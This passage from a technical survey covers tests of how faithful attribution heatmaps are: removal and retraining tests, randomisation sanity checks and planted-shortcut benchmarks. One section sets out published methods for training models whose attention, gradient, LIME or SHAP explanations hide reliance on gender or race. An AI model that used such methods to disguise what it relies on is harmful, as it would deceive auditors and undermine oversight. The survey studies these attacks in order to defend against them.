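A different attribution scores best on each measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The top attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

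Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these results is a measurement error. A list of scores can be read as estimates of the effect of removing each feature, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out a set of features that is enough for the model's prediction, and each measure tests a different reading. On this view, there is no single correct measure, and one should decide how the scores are meant to be read before choosing a measure to test them.

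They apply this to notices that tell people why a lender refused them credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. But the score would drop by 4 if the applicant fixed just one of the two interacting factors, and by at most 3 if the applicant fixed one that the notice names. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it.

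Leave-one-out scores would fix this case, but if two factors each trigger the same penalty, both would get a score of zero. The purpose of the notice can rule out some measures and still leave more than one to choose from.

### Why results from different models are hard to compare

A higher AOPC for one model than for another doesn't necessarily mean that an attribution method explains the first model more faithfully. Consider the toy head and a second head that gives the same output for the full review but keeps its attention weights at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 even when words are missing. Ranking the words as "acting", "superb", "overall" gives an AOPC of 0.63 on the original head and 0.88 on the second.

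The two heads also allow different ranges of AOPC. Over all possible rankings, it runs from −0.38 to 0.96 on the original head and from 0.5 to 1 on the second. Edin and colleagues proposed normalised AOPC in 2024 to correct for this:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The ranking then scores 0.75 on both heads, so the difference between the raw values came entirely from the heads. Finding the exact limits requires considering every order of removal, which is only feasible for short inputs, so longer ones need an approximate search. Normalisation doesn't change which method scores best on a given input, so it can't resolve disagreements between measures.

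### When the altered input is unlike anything the model has seen

All these tests rely on the assumption that a change in the output reflects the importance of what was removed. But an image with black squares or a sentence with half its words blanked is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect in a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They ran the same deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three fill the patches with a constant: a black value darker than any in the test scans, a white value brighter than any, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patches. The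 table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, random removal lowered the model's confidence almost as fast as the best method and slightly faster than HiResCAM, apparently because almost any set of black patches disrupts the model. Attention masking separated the methods from random scores far more clearly. The best method also changed, from gradient-weighted rollout with black patches to Grad-CAM with white or lowest-intensity ones, though the gaps between them were small.

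The study also identified an unfair comparison unrelated to fill-in. The deletion test tracks one class, and Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout are class-specific, but plain attention scores are not. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific heatmaps over all three classes, gradient-weighted rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409 with attention masking, about the same as last-layer attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413). Grad-CAM worsened to 0.475. Part of the class-specific methods' lead therefore came from computing heatmaps for the class that the test measures. However, the averaging also used absolute gradients, which may have weakened the methods in other ways. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models.

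### Retraining on the altered images

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), from 2019, computes a heatmap for every image in the dataset, replaces the top-scoring pixels with a fixed value and trains a new model on the altered images, so that the images it is tested on resemble its training data. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed pixels must have contained information about the class. Each attribution method needs its own retrained model, so comparing many methods takes a lot of compute.

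Retraining also lets the new model use the position of the removed pixels to identify the class, which researchers call class information leakage. Suppose an attribution method always marks a strip on the left of cat pictures and on the right of dog pictures. Once those strips are removed, the new model can recognise cats by the blank strip on the left, so its accuracy stays high and, by ROAR's criterion, the removed pixels didn't matter.

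*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes another flaw in ROAR. If two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in a second and hardly at all in the rest, a retrained model can tell them apart as long as either of these pixels remains, so its accuracy falls only when both are gone. ROAR therefore gives the same result for an attribution of 1 and 2, which matches the differences, and for an attribution of 2 and 1, which reverses them. The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the image. If one axis lay along the difference between the two images, removing a single coordinate would be enough to lower the accuracy.

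GOAR shifts each image in the direction opposite to its attribution instead of blanking pixels. It then uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to make the result look natural again before retraining. This requires a diffusion model suited to the data, and that model might restore some of the evidence that the shift removed.

A more basic problem with all retraining is that the new model may learn to use features that the original ignored. If the original recognises birds by their beaks and the retrained model learns to use feathers once the beaks are removed, its accuracy will stay high even though the heatmap correctly highlighted the beaks. ROAR measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain rather than what the original model used.

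### A less conspicuous fill-in

Remove and Debias (ROAD), from 2022, reduces the leakage by replacing each removed pixel with a mixture of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, a pixel between neighbours with values of 100 and 140 might become 118. This makes the removed pixels harder for a model to detect, so their pattern reveals less about the class.

The method relies on neighbouring pixels having similar values, so it only works for images. In text, averaging the words on either side of "superb" would not give a sensible replacement. Interpolation can also preserve the information the test is supposed to remove. For example, it fills in a pixel in the middle of a black ear as black. Park and colleagues add that ROAD shares both flaws they found in ROAR.

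### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing and uses this copy to test every attribution method. The random masks don't depend on any heatmap, so they can't reveal the class, and the amount of training doesn't grow with the number of methods.

The test then removes a random selection of the high-scoring parts, but never more than the share *β* of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. With 196 patches and a *β* of 10%, it can remove at most 19. If a heatmap marks 50 patches and the test would normally remove half of them, the limit lowers the number from 25 to 19. The test then measures how much accuracy falls.

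To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues took heatmaps for a convolutional network and replaced between 0% and 100% of them with noise, in steps of 20%. Noisier heatmaps should rank lower. The table shows how well this expected order correlates with the order each measure gives when the most important pixels are removed first. The signs are set so that 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad variant | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad variant | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
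|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the noisier heatmaps as *better*, probably because noise scatters holes across the whole picture, which can do more damage than removing the one compact area Grad-CAM marks. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, all four measures recovered the order perfectly. Much of F-Fidelity's success also comes from removing fewer pixels, since random partial removal without fine-tuning did as well in three of the four cases. The check assumes that the original heatmaps were better than noise.

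The main weakness of F-Fidelity is that it tests heatmaps on a fine-tuned copy of the model. Fine-tuning on incomplete images may make the copy rely on more of each image, so a heatmap that is faithful to the original model could do badly on the copy.

### Soft deletion

Soft deletion keeps the original model and avoids a fixed order of removal. It treats each token's score *sᵢ*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. In each random draw, it sets the embeddings of the dropped tokens to zero and compares the model's new probabilities *p′* for the next token with the original ones, *p*, using the Hellinger distance:

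*D* = √(½ Σ (√*p* − √*p′*)²)

This distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for ones that don't overlap. Dividing by *D*₀, the distance when every embedding is zero, gives two measures:

soft sufficiency = max(0, *D*₀ − *D*) / *D*₀

soft comprehensiveness = *D*(keeping each token with probability 1 − *sᵢ*) / *D*₀

Higher values are better for both. Huang and Chan pointed out a bias. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text and tends to get a better soft sufficiency, whichever words it prefers. They demonstrated this on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

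| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Random scores came second on soft sufficiency simply because they kept 80 words.

To correct the bias, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power *α*, chosen so that the new scores average to a target *π*. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the expected number of words kept falls from 1.8 to 1.26. They repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

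After the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency over five datasets, at 0.43. The other methods averaged 0.46 to 0.51, and none was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average soft comprehensiveness, at 0.92, but only because of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions where values reached 2.4. Without BoolQ, it would rank fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and the gradient method DeepLIFT. On the sentiment dataset for which Huang and Chan plotted full curves, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept (for sufficiency) or removed (for comprehensiveness) more than about half of the text.

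Soft deletion doesn't solve the off-distribution problem, though it was designed to. In Huang and Chan's formulation, every draw either keeps an embedding or sets it to zero, and the deletion is soft only when averaged over many draws. Each altered text is therefore as unnatural as in ordinary deletion. They acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Training the model for removal

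Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that no choice of fill-in makes a removal test valid if the model was never trained to handle missing tokens. For an attribution to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and that the model was trained to handle that kind of intervention. Without such training, a match between scores and effects shows only that the attribution predicts how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

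Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company whose own model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition by design. It was trained to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, had been replaced by a mask token, so masked inputs resemble its training data. BERT meets the condition only in part. Its original training included mask tokens, but a classifier built on it is usually trained on complete texts, and deletion tests may mask nearly every word.

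The condition is too strict for some purposes. If users will send a model incomplete text, its output on that text matters even if it wasn't trained on such text. The argument for the condition is strongest when a test uses altered inputs to infer what the model relied on in the original input.

Training a model on masked inputs also changes what the test measures. The model may learn to infer a missing word from its neighbours, so masking "Francisco" after "San" could have almost no effect, even if the model relies on "Francisco" whenever it is there. The score then reflects how hard the word is to guess as well as how much the model uses it. An existing model can meet the condition only through further training on masked inputs, and the test results then describe the retrained model.

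## Do explanations change when the model changes, and only then?

The removal tests in the previous section change the input, but one can also keep the input fixed and change the model. A heatmap that stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned can't explain what the model learned. The opposite fault is a heatmap that changes when the model and its prediction have hardly changed.

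### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the weight test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and computed a new heatmap after each step until the whole network was random. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second model until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the model can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A method that depends on what a model has learned should give clearly different heatmaps for the ordinary model and the altered one.

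They measured how similar two heatmaps were in four ways: the rank correlation of the scores; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small regions of two images; and the similarity of their edge directions.

The result can depend on whether the measure uses absolute values. Suppose that randomising the last layer of the toy model changes the values of the three words from 4, 1 and 0 to −4, −1 and 0. The products of weight and value then change from 1, 0.5 and 0 to −1, −0.5 and 0. The rank correlation between the two lists is −1 with signs but 1 with absolute values, the same as if the products hadn't changed. The attention weights themselves don't change, because the model computes them before the last layer. For the same reason, attention rollout can't change until the randomisation reaches an attention block.

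The models were convolutional and fully connected networks, not transformers. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method computes the gradient but also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, an activation function that turns negative values into zero. Its heatmap for an image of a bird stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this heatmap by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

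Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The signed rank correlation between their original maps and those from the randomised model fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high and the bird's outline remained visible. In the label test, both methods still traced the shape of a handwritten digit for a model that had only memorised random labels.

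### Why outlines survive

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. For some methods, especially guided backpropagation, the two looked very similar. A bird's outline in a heatmap therefore does not show that the model recognised the bird by its shape, since an edge detector would draw much the same outline.

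One cause is the design of convolutional networks, since even a network with a single random filter can produce edges in its gradient map. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLU units near it are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

Another cause is multiplication by the input. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If their gradients are 3, −2, 0.5 and −1, input × gradient gives 0, 0, 0.5 and −1. Unrelated gradients of −1, 4, 2 and 0.3 give 0, 0, 2 and 0.3. Both heatmaps are blank on the first two pixels and coloured on the last two, because a pixel value of 0 gives a product of 0 whatever the gradient is.

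*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. On an image classifier, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the heatmaps from before and after the weights were randomised.

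They also ran the test on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews. The cosine similarity between the old and new word scores fell to about zero with either version of the method. They explain that the entries of an embedding have no visible structure like the outline of an object, and that the positive and negative products largely cancel when summed into a word's score.

This is good evidence that Integrated Gradients depends on BERT's learned weights, though it comes from only about ten sentences. It is weaker evidence that text differs from images, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Signed rank correlation, which they used for both, fell close to zero in each case.

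### Does the result depend on the task?

A heatmap may also stay the same when the model changes because it is correct for both models. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network therefore responds to the digit, as does a trained network, which uses it to determine the class. Similar heatmaps for the two networks then don't show that the method ignores the model. Many ImageNet photographs show one centred object and raise the same problem.

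Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which a trained model should use a different part of the image than a random model would. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because its heatmaps, like those of the plain gradient, highlighted the part that mattered and differed visibly from those of a random network.

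These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent, but not that it depends on it enough to be useful for debugging. Someone debugging an ImageNet classifier needs a heatmap that changes when that classifier breaks, and success on pairs of photographs doesn't guarantee this. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the heatmaps by eye on only a few examples. They conclude that the randomisation test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

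### Noise gets the best score

Many papers have used the weight test to rank methods, on the view that a bigger change is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why this goes wrong. Apart from small constants, one factor of SSIM is

2 × covariance of the two maps / (variance of the first + variance of the second)

If both maps have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, this factor is 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance and the factor are both about 0. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

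The ranking also conflicts with removal tests. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation were much better at finding influential regions than the plain gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three on the weight test. Several of the researchers had helped invent relevance propagation and so had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise follows from the formula.

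They give three further reasons why even a faithful heatmap may change only partly when just the top layers are random:

- **Ignored features:** if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can use it, so its score should stay near zero whatever happens higher up.
- **Skip connections:** these copy a layer's input past the layer, like the residual connections in a transformer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 image classifier, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also have remained similar.
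- **Large activations:** random weights usually preserve the dominance of large values. Take two groups with equal numbers of units, one with activations ten times as large as the other. If the larger group's contribution to the next neuron is positive, the smaller group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap, but can't rank methods that pass.

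Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a method is faithful. Attention weights in the toy head depend on learned queries and keys, so they would change when those become random. Yet in the trained head, "acting" has the largest weight even though removing it raises the output. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that input × gradient and relevance propagation pass after a small modification that takes the logits of all classes into account and sets some features' scores to zero. The modification may improve the heatmaps, but passing doesn't show that it does, because deleting features in a way that varies with the weights also makes the heatmaps from before and after randomization less alike.

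### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed Smooth MPRT, a variant of the model parameter randomisation test. It averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised models, and it randomises layers from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that had favoured gradient methods. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one convolutional network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for some of the differences but not most of them.

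Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the heatmaps directly. It sorts the scores of each heatmap into bins, computes the entropy *H* of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole model becomes random:

score = (*H*_random − *H*_trained) / *H*_trained

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random model has nothing orderly to explain, so its heatmap should be more disordered. A heatmap of pure noise has about the same entropy for both models, so it scores about 0.

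The new tests changed the rankings. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods on Efficient MPRT, and no method was best on every model and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also found that every method responded to randomisation to some degree. If any change counts as a pass, they all pass, including guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged a failure because its heatmaps changed so little. A yes-or-no test therefore needs a threshold for how much change counts.

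Hedström and colleagues checked the tests themselves by measuring how consistent each one is. A good test should give the same results after a tiny disturbance to the model or the input and different results after a severe one. Averaged over 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61 out of 1, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. The improvement is small, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

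Efficient MPRT can also penalise a method whose heatmap changes completely, because the entropy of a histogram doesn't depend on where each score occurs. If randomisation changed the scores of three words from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0.5, every word would have a new score, but the entropy would be the same and the method would score 0.

### Randomising vision transformers

These image experiments all used older networks, so they don't show how the methods behave on vision transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* includes the weight test on ViT-B/16. The method that kept the most structure was a version of relevance propagation with the *αβ*-rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative terms of a sum. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, terms of 6 and −2 that share a relevance of 2 receive 4 and −2. After full randomisation, this method's heatmaps still had a rank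 correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the originals.

Multiplication by the pixel values is a likely reason, since the rule uses them in the first layer. Unrandomised lower layers can't be the reason, because no learned weights were left.

The paper defends the method by examining the routes relevance takes from the logit to the pixels. Different routes can produce the same heatmap. For example, if half of a patch's relevance arrives through one neuron and half through another, shifting all of it to the first neuron changes the routes but not the patch's score. When whole routes were compared, the trained and randomised models differed about as much as two random models did. Images with similar heatmaps did not reliably have similar routes, as the correlation between the two measures was at most 0.19.

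This distance is a weak defence, because small differences at each step compound along a route. If two models' choices overlapped by 0.9 at each of 24 steps, their overlap over whole routes would be 0.9²⁴, or 0.08, and the distance would be 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Almost any change to the weights could therefore produce a large distance. Users also see only the heatmap, and the paper concedes that it fails the test.

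Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, ran the test on small vision transformers for medical images, with about 250,000 weights each. These models compute a class score for every patch and average the scores to get the logit, so the map of patch scores is a built-in explanation. Angelakis compared this map with five attribution methods, using 28 images from seven datasets.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
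|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map hardly changed by cosine similarity, but its highest-scoring tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading when all scores are positive and nearly equal. For example, scores of 10, 11 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with 12, 11 and 10, although the order is reversed.

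Angelakis concludes that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. The table doesn't support this, because the method's top patches overlapped more than twice as much as chance would predict, and only rollout's overlapped more. With 28 images, small differences between methods mean little. The models had also learned little on some datasets (the F1 score on retinal scans was 0.27), and on those the trained model may not differ much from a random one.

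Gradient-weighted rollout is the most puzzling case. Its cosine similarity of 1.000 suggests that its maps don't change at all when the model changes, but its rank correlation suggests that the patches are ranked differently. On the same kind of model, it had the best deletion and insertion results of any method. A very even map can still rank patches usefully, but the differences would be almost invisible in a heatmap whose colours follow the raw scores.

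### Maps that change when the prediction doesn't

A heatmap that changes with the model is of little use if it also changes for no good reason. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images too slightly for people to see and without changing the classifier's prediction, yet the highest-scoring pixels often moved to quite different parts of the image. They showed this for several gradient-based methods on convolutional networks.

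The function 1 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), from the section on gradients, shows how this is possible. It equals 1 at *x* = 0 and again at *x* = 0.00314, but its slope is 10 at the first point and −10 at the second. Any method based on the slope therefore gives opposite explanations for the same output.

Both slopes are correct, however, so the fault lies in how people interpret them. A gradient map describes the effect of tiny changes to one input. It can do that faithfully and still be useless as a general account of why the model recognised a cat. If the effects of tiny changes differ between two nearly identical photographs, a method that gave both the same map would miss a real difference in how the model responds to changes in each.

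In other cases, the map changes although the model's behaviour does not. Kindermans and colleagues showed this by shifting the input by a constant. Suppose a model computes 2*x*, so that *x* = 3 gives an output of 6 and input × gradient also gives 6. If we record every input as one unit higher and the model subtracts the extra 2, it computes 2*x* − 2. The input, now 4, still gives an output of 6, but input × gradient gives 8. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 also changes from 6 to 8. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the 6, because a missing input, previously 0, is now recorded as 1.

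*Playing the Network Backward* reports maximum sensitivity for vision transformers, which is the largest change in a heatmap found under small changes to the image. On ViT-B/16, it was 1.29 for the plain gradient, 1.06 for Chefer and colleagues' first method, 0.46 for AttnLRP and 0.17 for the *αβ*-rule. These figures show how much the methods differ in ordinary use, but they don't measure how far a heatmap could move if someone searched for the most damaging change to the image.

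The *αβ*-rule did best on one half of the question and worst on the other. It gave the most stable heatmaps, but they also kept the most structure when the model lost everything it had learned. A heatmap that depends mostly on the image will tend to show both results. As an extreme case, Angelakis included a fixed list of random numbers as a control. Because the list never changes, it had a perfect cosine similarity of 1.000 under input noise.

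The results on BERT also show that the stability of explanations is a poor indicator of what a model has learned. For Integrated Gradients, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured a maximum sensitivity (lower is more stable) of 0.33 with the trained weights and 0.28 after they had randomised nearly all the layers. Stability is therefore useful only in a method already shown to respond to changes in the model.

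A fairer test changes the model slightly and checks that the heatmap also changes only slightly. Angelakis did this by converting the small transformers to 8-bit arithmetic. The converted models gave the same prediction as the originals in 99.98% of nearly a million comparisons, and 97% of the top tenth of patches in the built-in maps stayed the same. This stability, together with the near-chance overlap after randomisation, is what we would want from an explanation. The result covers only the built-in maps, because Angelakis did not run the attribution methods on the converted models.

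### Models trained to mislead

So far, this section has not considered models trained to mislead. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can train it so that its explanations look harmless. Three studies from 2020 showed this for the main families of methods.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues trained text models, including BERT, to put very little attention on words they should not use, such as those that reveal gender. The models still relied on these words, and their accuracy fell surprisingly little. People who saw a biased model's attention heatmaps concluded that it did not use gender. The dispute over recurrent models was about whether other attention weights could give the same predictions, whereas here the researchers deliberately trained the models to produce misleading weights.

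The toy head shows why attention is poor evidence here. "Superb" contributes 1 to the output through a weight of 1/4 and a value of 4. A weight of 1/20 and a value of 20 would contribute the same amount, but an attention heatmap would show the word at 5% instead of 25%. Multiplying the weight by the value would show that the two contributions are equal, but it would not reveal the word's contribution if the model first moved the information to another token and read it from there.

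Wang and colleagues found a similar result for gradients in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. Their altered BERT models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on sentiment analysis, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the gradient heatmaps mostly highlighted irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of".

Methods that only use the model's outputs can also be fooled. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built classifiers for criminal risk and credit that based their decisions on race or gender, while the explanations named harmless features as the main reasons. This fooled LIME more consistently than SHAP. The classifiers used tabular data instead of text or images, but the weakness is general because LIME and KernelSHAP infer how a model treats a real input from its outputs on artificial ones, which the model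 may treat differently. Removal tests that use unnatural inputs have the same weakness.

Randomisation tests can't detect any of this. The misleading heatmaps come from learned weights, so they usually disappear when the test randomises those weights, and the method passes.

### Defences

Making the model smoother is one defence against fragile heatmaps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations of an image classifier with Softplus, log(1 + exp(*x*)), which has no sharp corner at zero, and used a smooth approximation for the operation that takes the maximum of neighbouring values. Integrated Gradients then predicted the effect of small changes much more accurately. If one makes these replacements only to compute the explanation, the heatmap describes a slightly different model from the one in use. Smoothing would help transformers less, because BERT and ViT already use a smooth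 activation, and much of the noise in their gradients comes from the softmax and normalisation.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, without changing the model. On ViT-B/16, its maximum sensitivity was 0.60, compared with 1.29 for the plain gradient. However, it takes 50 backward passes instead of one, and the averaging may remove fine detail that the model uses along with the noise.

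A third approach trains the model to have stable explanations. Angelakis added a training objective that rewards agreement between the built-in maps at two depths, and between maps computed with rounded and unrounded numbers. Where the gradient of this objective opposes the gradient for classification, the procedure removes the opposing part, so training for stability interferes less with accuracy. Compared with simply adding the objective, removing the opposing part raised the cosine similarity of maps with and without input noise from 0.993 to 0.995. The rank correlation and the overlap of the top patches did not improve significantly. A fully random model scored 0.963 on cosine similarity, so this small rise is weak evidence of better explanations.

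None of these techniques was designed to handle a developer who wants to deceive. The most direct check for deception is to change the suspected feature in realistic inputs, without relying on the heatmap. If swapping "he" for "she" in a job applicant's biography changes the prediction, the model depends on that word, even if the word receives little attention or gradient. However, the auditor has to suspect the right feature, and the model can still infer gender from other words in the biography. For LIME and KernelSHAP, replacing removed features with realistic content makes it harder for a model to treat the test inputs differently from real ones, but it also gives some credit to features that only help to predict the removed ones.

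Errors in attributions matter more now that attributions are used in other methods as well as shown to people as heatmaps. *Playing the Network Backward* lists recent work that uses them to correct models that rely on irrelevant features, to steer the text a language model generates and to locate the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. If an attribution used in this way ignores the weights, or reflects what a developer wanted it to show, the error passes into the next model, perhaps without anyone looking at a heatmap.

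## Do the methods find the answer when it is known?

In a known-answer test, researchers build a dataset in which one feature determines the label, train a model on it and check whether an attribution points to that feature. This way they know what the model relied on and don't have to infer it from altered inputs, as they would in a removal test.

Suppose the made-up word "zork" appears in every positive training review and no negative one, and the toy head learns to give it a value of 12. If "zork" replaces "overall" in the three-word review and has the same attention score of 0, the output rises to 4.5.

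| Word | Attention weight | Weight × value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.25 | 1 | −0.17 |
| acting | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| zork | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |

Attention weights fail this test because they rank "acting" first. The other two methods pass, although they differ on the sign of the scores for "superb" and "acting". A planted feature can therefore reveal a bad method, but it provides little evidence of how well a method scores the rest of the input.

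### Making sure the model uses the feature

A model may ignore a planted feature if it can predict the label in some other way. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models to have known differences in feature importance and found that some methods tend to credit features that matter less. One test depended on a background classifier using an object that correlated with the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that the classifier could use the background alone. They also examined another team's photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. A model trained on these photographs was accurate when it saw only the animal, only the background, or both, so the background was not the one correct answer.

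Their solution is to make the original content less informative by keeping each image's label with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise. They then plant a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. With *r* = 0.5, that is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must be using the planted feature. On 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

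A model can also use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model may use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when the watermark is missing there. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere a planted feature could have appeared.

### Shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three kinds of shortcut:

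- **One token:** its presence determines the label.
- **Token in context:** it determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens determines the label.

They enlarged each dataset by 20% with altered texts. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

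To check that the models used the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time. A BERT trained on the original data scored 50%, so the other words did not help. These results show that the planted tokens determined the predicted class, but the other words could still have had small effects on the logit.

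The table shows the share of planted tokens in IMDb reviews that each method ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair).

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of gradient entries | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
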